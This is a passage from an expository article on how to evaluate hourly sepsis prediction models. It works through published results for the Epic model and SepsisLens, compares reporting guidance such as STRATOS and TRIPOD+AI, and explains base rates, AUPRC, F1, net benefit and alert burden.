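Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters. Each of the four health systems had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of septic encounters. They report precision at that recall but not AUPRC or F1, so the last three columns here are calculated from their figures.

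| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Precision | Precision / base rate | F1 | F1 / floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 3.2 | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 4.1 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 7.1 | 0.35 | 5.2 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 11 | 0.30 | 8.5 |

Oregon has the highest precision and F1, but only because it has the most sepsis. The model ranks patients best at MetroHealth. If all four systems had Emory's base rate of 3.5%, precision calculated with the odds formula would be about 11% in Michigan, 15% in Oregon, 27% at Emory and 35% at MetroHealth. These figures are rough because hospitals with less sepsis also have different patients without sepsis.

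The base rates in the table were calculated after exclusions. The model's developer advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who became septic in that hour before having one. In Michigan, this removed 30% of septic encounters and lowered the base rate from 5.9% to 4.1%. Dividing the precision of 13% by 5.9% instead of 4.1% would give a lift of 2.2, which is too low.

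Wong and colleagues suggest that the model more easily finds sepsis that begins outside the hospital. At Michigan and Oregon, both large referral centres, fewer than half of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth. Four sites are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as how complex the patients were.

The study then scored each 15-minute prediction at the same thresholds, based on whether sepsis began within four hours. The article's text doesn't give the base rate, but readers can calculate it with the odds formula from the reported recall, false positive rate and number of alerts per true alarm.

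| Health system | AUROC | Recall | Alerts per true alarm | Implied base rate | Precision / base rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.75 | 25% | 69 | 0.2% | 6 | 0.03 |
| Oregon | 0.82 | 42% | 60 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.03 |
| Emory | 0.86 | 44% | 24 | 0.3% | 14 | 0.08 |
| MetroHealth | 0.86 | 37% | 43 | 0.3% | 9 | 0.04 |

The model's ranking is informative, even though a precision of 2% or an F1 of 0.03 looks poor on its own. The floor for F1 here is about 0.005, and even in Michigan a flagged prediction is about six times as likely as an average one to precede sepsis by less than four hours. Staff would still face 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one. In a simulation, silencing the alarm for eight hours after it sounded cut the number of alerts substantially, but precision stayed low.

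A longer forecast horizon raises precision but lowers AUROC. At Emory, precision rose from 4% for a four-hour horizon to 14% for the rest of the stay, while AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The implied base rate rose from about 0.3% to about 3.3%, so precision fell from 14 times the base rate to about 4 times.

These results are better than those for the model's first version. Dutta and colleagues recount that a well-known 2021 validation of that version found an AUROC of 0.63, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, add that the threshold flagged 18% of hospitalisations. These figures imply a base rate of about 6.5%, a precision 1.8 times that rate and an F1 of 0.18, against a floor of 0.12. The second version's F1 in Massachusetts was only slightly higher, at 0.20,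 but the floor there was much lower, at 0.057.

Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer still. At 60% recall, Wong and colleagues found precisions of 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second, and the second was better at every site and threshold. The second version also depended less on treatment already under way. When the researchers moved the event earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, clinicians were seeing the second version's alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt cultures and antibiotics, which help to label the patient as septic. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

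Tuttle and colleagues tested the version of the model without local tuning, and only part of their results can be read this way. Per hospitalisation, a recall of 62% and a precision of 14.5% give an F1 of 0.235, or 3.7 times the floor. Per prediction, their precision of 4% matches Emory's, but they give no base rate, so we can't tell whether the lift is similar. We can't use the lower bound to set a limit either, because their AUROC of 0.62 is an average over hours of stay.

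### SepsisLens and the models it beats

Ou and Li compared SepsisLens with seven other trained models on hourly data from MIMIC-IV, with a six-hour horizon. The table shows four of the eight models. GRU-D is a recurrent network that tracks the time since each measurement, and SepsisCalc builds clinical scores into its predictions. "False alarms" is the average share of hours with an alarm in stays without sepsis, and "septic stays caught" is the share of septic stays with at least one alarm before onset.

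| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 | Septic stays caught | False alarms | False alarms at 95% of septic stays caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepsisLens | 0.939 | 0.474 | 0.504 | 83% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Transformer | 0.909 | 0.293 | 0.407 | 88% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| GRU-D | 0.905 | 0.299 | 0.418 | 92% | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| SepsisCalc | 0.910 | 0.271 | 0.396 | 94% | 9.7% | 10.9% |

The paper does not give the share of hours that are positive. Every model was tested on the same hours, so SepsisCalc's AUROC and AUPRC limit that share to at most about 7%. The lift is therefore at least 6 for SepsisLens and at least 4 for the Transformer. SepsisLens has 1.6 times the Transformer's lift whatever the base rate is, because the base rate cancels out of the ratio.

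SepsisLens scores higher than the Transformer on AUROC, AUPRC and F1. The seemingly small difference in AUROC means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9.1% to 6.1%. In a 20-bed unit without septic patients, the false alarm rates correspond to about 0.9 alarms an hour for SepsisLens and 1.7 for the Transformer. Part of that reduction comes from a stricter threshold, since SepsisLens also missed more septic stays.

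The last column removes this difference by setting each threshold to catch at least 95% of septic stays. SepsisLens still beats the Transformer, but its lead over GRU-D almost disappears, at 10.0% against 10.2%, although its AUPRC is nearly 60% higher. Its advantage therefore seems to lie among the highest-scoring hours. That would help a hospital that wants only the most certain alarms, but it would make little difference to one that wants to catch almost every septic stay.

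Ou and Li state how common sepsis was in two cohorts. In both, the AUROC and AUPRC look impossible together if the stated share is used as the base rate. This is because the share is a proportion of stays, while AUROC and AUPRC are calculated over hours.

| Cohort | Septic stays | AUROC | AUPRC | Minimum AUPRC if that were the hourly base rate | Highest possible hourly base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
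| eICU | 20% | 0.948 | 0.219 | 0.63 | 3.3% |
| Private hospital | 9.4% | 0.973 | 0.404 | 0.58 | 4.3% |

In eICU, the true lift is at least 6.6, but dividing AUPRC by the share of septic stays gives 1.1, about what a random ranking would give. The same division gives 4.3 for the private hospital, where the true lift is at least 9. The eICU data are also a case-control sample, so even a correct hourly lift would not apply to a ward.

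On MIMIC-III the model scored an AUROC of 0.996, an AUPRC of 0.763 and an F1 of 0.747. The three numbers are consistent, but Ou and Li warn that every model did unusually well on this dataset and suspect that the definition of the event made the task too easy. Reading the numbers in order cannot reveal such a problem, because a model can produce an excellent ranking for reasons that have little to do with forecasting.

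The paper also contains a clear case of a good AUPRC with a poor F1. The F1 of 0.504 comes from a threshold tuned on validation data. When the researchers later used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the same model, AUPRC stayed at 0.474, but F1 fell to 0.330 and the share of false alarm hours rose from 4.6% to 22.3%. Even without the first F1, a reader could tell that the threshold was the cause, because with an AUPRC of 0.474, some threshold must give an F1 of at least 0.37.

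F1 at the fixed threshold also ranks the designs wrongly. SepsisLens has the highest AUPRC of the experiment's five variants but only the fourth-highest F1. One variant, which mixes the clinical variables early, has an F1 of 0.373 with a slightly lower AUPRC of 0.464. Ou and Li attribute the lower false alarm rates of such variants to how their scores are distributed, not to a better choice of alarms. Their training gives extra weight to positive hours, which tends to raise scores and would make 0.5 too low a threshold.

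### An AUPRC close to the base rate

Peng and colleagues' forecasts from bedside waveforms come much closer to chance. With warnings of two, four and six hours, AUROC for sepsis was 0.629, 0.619 and 0.629, and AUPRC was 0.036, 0.032 and 0.030. At the two-hour warning, the lower bound implies a base rate of at most 3.0%, so the lift could be as low as 1.2. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to a lift of about 1.7. Either way, the top of the ranking is weak, although an AUROC of 0.63 means that the model's overall ranking is better than chance.

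AUPRC fell by a sixth between the two-hour and six-hour warnings, while AUROC was the same at both. The model may find fewer urgent cases when it has to predict further ahead, but the base rate can also change with the warning time, and a slightly lower base rate at six hours could produce the same fall. Peng and colleagues expect low AUROCs on these tasks because the models receive only waveforms and have to predict across a gap.

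Siddappa and colleagues do state their hourly base rate, 1.79%. They used public records of 40,336 intensive-care patients and trained the same type of model ten times, changing only how it dealt with missing measurements. Four of the ten results show the range:

| Treatment of missing values | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the patient's last value | 0.787 | 0.068 | 3.8 |
| Leave gaps for the model to handle | 0.744 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
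| Insert the average from the training data | 0.733 | 0.054 | 3.0 |
| Reconstruct values with a masked autoencoder | 0.722 | 0.049 | 2.7 |

Chance does not explain these lifts, because the test set included 880 septic patients. Even if each counted as a single observation, the 95% interval for the lowest AUPRC would run from about 0.037 to 0.065, well above the base rate of 0.018. These results fall between the second and third patterns, with a moderate AUROC and a lift somewhat above 2. The researchers deliberately withheld the hour of stay and any record of which values were missing, so a model with both would probably do better.

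After calibration, no predicted probability exceeded 27%, so the common default threshold of 50% would give an F1 of zero even though the ranking would be the same.

The same models look stronger when scored by patient. Sepsis occurred in 7.3% of patients, and flagging the riskiest 10% gave precisions of 26% to 30% and recalls of 35% to 41%. The resulting F1 is 0.30 to 0.35, against a floor of 0.14. Precision is still only about four times the base rate, and roughly seven in ten flagged patients never developed sepsis.

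With so many false alarms on the list, small changes to the model can replace many of the patients on it. Siddappa and colleagues compared the lists produced by different ways of handling missing values. Among the eight methods that fill gaps with averages or reconstructed values, 22 of the 28 pairs had no statistically significant difference in patient-level AUROC. Yet only 52% to 75% of the patients flagged by either method in a pair were flagged by both. Filling gaps by repeating the last value changed the list even more. In a 100-bed unit that flags ten patients, switching to that method would replace about four of the ten.

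## What to report and how to choose

If papers stated the base rate of the rows used to compute each score, much of the arithmetic in the last section would be unnecessary. Current guidance recommends reporting calibration and clinical usefulness as well as ranking, but it is mostly written for models that make one prediction per patient. An hourly alarm also needs measures of how many patients it flags and how many false alarms staff have to answer.

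### What the guidance asks for

The STRATOS initiative published its recommendations in December 2025. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* lists four things that every evaluation of a medical prediction model should report:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which sets observed frequencies against predicted probabilities
- a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, with a decision curve showing it over a range of thresholds
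- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome

In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues call both AUPRC and F1 inadvisable. They consider the precision-recall curve acceptable but not essential. They also accept reporting precision alongside negative predictive value, or recall alongside specificity.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what authors should report and leaves the choice of performance measures to them. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) sets discrimination and calibration as the minimum and doesn't cover AUPRC or F1, but several of its items still apply to both measures. Authors should report the prediction horizon, how they chose any threshold, the number of events in each analysis, and confidence intervals. If they rebalanced the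 training data, they should explain how they corrected the probabilities. If patients contribute several records each, they should also give the number of patients. A sepsis paper could arguably meet these requirements by reporting the numbers of patients and septic patients, without reporting how many hours were positive.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends measures for image analysis according to the task. For finding objects in an image, it recommends average precision or a similar measure, together with a score such as Fβ. It rules out AUROC for that task because true negatives can't be counted, a reason that doesn't apply to sepsis forecasting. Where a decision weighs costs against benefits, it recommends net benefit or expected cost.

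In their 2021 sepsis review, Moor and colleagues recommended always reporting AUPRC at a horizon of three or four hours, along with the prevalence. AUROC does not depend on prevalence as long as the score distributions within each class stay the same, so they are wrong to give that dependence as a reason. Another of their reasons, that AUPRC allows a comparison with random guessing, also applies to AUROC. Their advice to use a common horizon is more useful. The prevalences in their review, from 3.3% to 63.6%, are shares of patients, not of hours.

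| Guidance | Ranking | Calibration | Usefulness | AUPRC and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATOS | AUROC | Plot | Net benefit with decision curve | Inadvisable |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors choose and justify | Plot | Suggests decision curves | Not mentioned |
| *Metrics Reloaded* | Depends on the task | If the task needs it | Net benefit or expected cost | Average precision and Fβ for finding objects |
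| Moor and colleagues | AUPRC alongside other measures | No recommendation | No recommendation | AUPRC always |

The first three agree that ranking alone is not enough, but their agreement is not independent, because Collins, Moons, van Smeden and Van Calster are authors of all three. They differ on some points, including balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall for positives and recall for negatives. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest it for imbalanced data, but Van Calster and colleagues reject it because it ignores the costs of errors at the chosen threshold.

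STRATOS and the sepsis reviewers disagree about AUPRC. A sensible compromise is to report the STRATOS essentials and add AUPRC, next to its base rate, to describe the top of the ranking. Yèche and colleagues prefer AUPRC to AUROC for rare events, but they warn that AUPRC can rise because of improvements at precisions too low for any hospital to use. They therefore also report recall at 50% precision.

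### Calibration when most risks are tiny

Rare outcomes make calibration plots hard to draw. In the comparison of missing-data methods by Siddappa and colleagues, the calibrated hourly risks never exceeded 27%, so at most three of ten equal-width bins contained any predictions. They recommend bins based on quantiles of the predictions, and a smooth curve would also avoid the empty bins. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 0.002, but a small average gap doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that gave every hour the base rate of 1.79% would have no gap at all.

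A score that is well calibrated for each hour can still misstate a patient's risk over the whole stay. Siddappa and colleagues also used each patient's highest hourly risk as their risk of ever developing sepsis. These risks averaged 3.3% to 4.5%, depending on the method, while 7.3% of patients became septic. A paper should therefore plot calibration for the same unit of analysis and time horizon as the risk that staff will see.

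### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale by stating how much a false alarm matters. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* rows, and *t* is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile, then

net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

At *t* = 10%, the weight *t* / (1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. At about this threshold, model B raised 172 true alarms and 500 false ones in 100,000 patient-hours. Its net benefit is 0.00172 − 0.00500 / 9, or about +0.0012, the same as if it had raised 116 true alarms and no false ones.

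Flagging the upper half of model A's ranking catches all 1,000 positive hours but also flags 49,500 negative ones. The net benefit is 0.010 − 0.495 / 9 = −0.045. Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would be better off without this alarm.

Net benefit is positive exactly when precision is higher than *t*. In the four-site test of the Epic model, staff would have received 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one, depending on the site. Those alerts have a positive net benefit only if *t* is below about 4% at the best site and 1.4% at the worst.

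Clinicians have to set *t*. For the STRATOS ovarian cancer example, discussions with clinicians in different countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. A sepsis alarm that prompts a brief look at the patient might justify a threshold of 1% or 2%, while starting antibiotics would need a higher one. A decision curve shows net benefit across the whole range of thresholds. The next table does the same for models A and B, assuming both are calibrated and the alarm sounds when the predicted risk reaches *t*. The last three columns give net benefit per 100,000 patient-hours.

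| *t* | False alarms accepted per true alarm | Flag every hour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 503 | 751 | 546 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 500 | 385 |
| 2% | 49 | −1,020 | 0 | 271 |
| 5% | 19 | −4,211 | 0 | 169 |
| 10% | 9 | −10,000 | 0 | 116 |

Model A is more useful at thresholds below about 1.3%, and model B is more useful above that. The two models have the same AUROC, and model B has the higher AUPRC regardless of what the hospital intends to do.

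Net benefit also differs between the two miscalibrated versions of model B, which had almost the same F1. At *t* = 10%, the version that understated risk has a net benefit of 98 per 100,000 hours, and the version that overstated it has 78.

On hourly data, the formula counts six correct alarms for one patient as six benefits, although the first may be the only one that changes the treatment. Hospitals can reduce this overcounting by calculating net benefit per stay, or by counting only the alarms that remain after silencing.

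### Patients warned and false alarms

The most direct measure of an alarm's success is the share of septic stays in which it sounds at least once within the horizon before onset.

This share means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose a system flags a random 10% of hours. The chance that it flags at least one of the six hours before onset is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If any alarm in the 24 hours before onset counts, the figure is 92%. (Real scores change slowly, so their alarms cluster and the chance level is lower.)

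A fair comparison therefore holds the share of septic stays caught constant, as Ou and Li did at 95% for SepsisLens. Lowering that requirement to 90% cut SepsisLens's false alarms from 2.4 to 1.6 hours per patient-day. In a 20-bed unit without septic patients, that means 33 false alarms a day instead of 48.

Lead time, the interval between an alarm and sepsis onset, can show losses that barely change AUROC. When Ou and Li removed the step that aligns data from before intensive care, AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.909, but median lead time fell from 7.2 to 1.8 hours.

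Lead time is also easy to inflate. In septic patients with 48 hours of data before onset, the random system above would typically give its first alarm at about hour 7. Its median lead time would be 41 hours, far longer than any useful model's. Researchers should therefore measure lead time only from alarms within the horizon, and report how many patients had no such alarm.

Alarms that come too late should be reported separately. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes a proposal by Yang and colleagues to have experts independently determine when sepsis began, then sort alarms into those before, around and after that time. This would show whether a model forecasts sepsis or mostly recognises it once it has begun.

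Precision can depend greatly on how repeated alerts are counted. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) matches each event to at most one alert, starting with the closest. If a patient gets an alert in each of the six hours before onset, hourly precision for that patient is 100%, but one-to-one matching gives 1/6, or 17%. The study also reports the number of alerts per detected event. Its matching window runs from two hours before an event to two hours after, so a matched alert is not necessarily a forecast.

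Silencing an alarm after it sounds reduces repeat alarms but, as in the Boston simulation, can also block a later warning. With a six-hour horizon and eight hours of silence, an alarm nine hours before onset counts as false and blocks any further alarm until one hour before onset. Researchers should therefore apply the silencing rule before calculating precision, lead time and the share of septic stays caught.

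A score that hovers around the threshold is a similar nuisance because it switches the alarm on and off. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counts these switches for each patient and measures how fast the score changes within ten minutes. A constant score would be perfectly stable but useless, so stability can only supplement the other measures.

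### How many alerts staff can answer

Precision depends on how many patients staff can check. In Siddappa and colleagues' comparison, flagging the riskiest 5% of patients gave a precision of 29% to 37%, depending on the method. Flagging the riskiest 20% lowered precision to between 21% and 23%.

As the last section showed, methods with similar AUROCs can flag different patients. One reason is that swapping scores among patients without sepsis leaves AUROC unchanged but can change which of them are flagged.

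The lists differed most when they were short. At an alert rate of 5%, the two least similar lists had 30.5% of their combined patients in common, so each contained fewer than half of the other's patients. Two random lists of that length would have under 3% in common. Neither list is worse if their precision is the same, but a hospital that updates its model should know how many patients on its list the update will replace.

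Staff do not always follow alerts, and they also check patients without one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the best number of alerts. In its example, each of 100 people has a 60% chance of requesting a service if flagged and a 10% chance if not, and the provider chooses among the requests at random. With 40 places, the best policy is to flag 60 people, which fills every place. With ten places, the best policy is to flag 30 people. Flagging only ten would produce about 15 requests, nine of them from people the model had not flagged.

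Chan and colleagues then simulated a sepsis programme in which one physician assistant covers 200 patients, using data from eight New York hospitals. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients per shift, they found 13% more septic patients on average with the researchers' model, because it ranked more of them near the top. Fixed thresholds that ignored staffing missed up to 40% of the cases that the best threshold would have found.

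These figures depend on the behaviour the simulation assumes. Chan and colleagues took the 60% and 10% from a clinical collaborator's experience, and in the main simulation the assistant chooses patients at random when there are too many to check. In another version, where the assistant prioritised high scores, the recommended thresholds stayed close to the best ones except when very few checks were possible.

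### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measures | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | AUROC and a scaled Brier score, plus false alarms at the required recall | Test patients, rows and labels |
| Choose a threshold | Net benefit, and precision at the number of alerts staff can answer | Base rate and silencing rule of the ward |
| Decide on deployment | Calibration, net benefit, septic stays warned, false alarms per patient-day, lead time | Patients and workflow of the hospital |
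| Compare sites | AUROC, and precision converted to a common base rate | Onset rule, eligible hours and unit |
| Compare horizons | AUROC and lift at each horizon | Model, patients and eligible hours |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Van Calster and colleagues consider such overall measures useful for choosing between models on the same data, because the correct probabilities always have the best expected score. When outcomes are rare, the raw scores look misleadingly similar. For example, Siddappa and colleagues' best and worst methods scored 0.01718 and 0.01737. Predicting the base rate for every hour would score about 0.0176, so the best method improved on that by about 2% and the worst by about 1%.

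Comparing sites works best with one model. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing different models through results from different datasets.

Good results on past records are not enough to deploy a sepsis model. Moor and colleagues argue that only large randomised trials that show better patient outcomes will bring these models into routine care. Measures from past data can still rule out a model whose alarms would have a negative net benefit or be too many for staff to answer.

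### A checklist for AUPRC and F1

A paper that reports AUPRC or F1 should give readers enough information to work out what a model with no skill would have scored on the same rows. TRIPOD+AI already covers the horizon, the number of events, confidence intervals and the threshold, but it does not specifically cover the AUPRC estimator or a timing baseline. The last column fills in the checklist for model B, with invented details where the earlier example gave none.

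| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Row type | Patient, stay, hour or alert, and which rows are eligible | One patient-hour, from admission to onset, discharge or day 7 |
| Horizon | Hours ahead, and the rule for onset | 6 hours before the SOFA rise |
| Counts | Positive rows, all rows, septic patients and all patients | 1,000 of 100,000 hours, 180 of 2,000 patients |
| Base rate | Share of positive rows after exclusions, sampling and weighting | 1.0%, so chance is 0.0101 for AUPRC and the floor is 0.020 for F1 |
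| Estimator | How the software calculates AUPRC and treats ties | Average precision with tied rows grouped, 0.148 |
| Interval | Resampling of whole patients | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Threshold rule | How and on which patients the authors chose it, with precision and recall | Highest F1 on validation patients, 10.3%, giving F1 0.205, precision 26%, recall 17% |
| Simple baseline | A model that knows only the hour of stay, scored on the same rows | AUPRC 0.015 |
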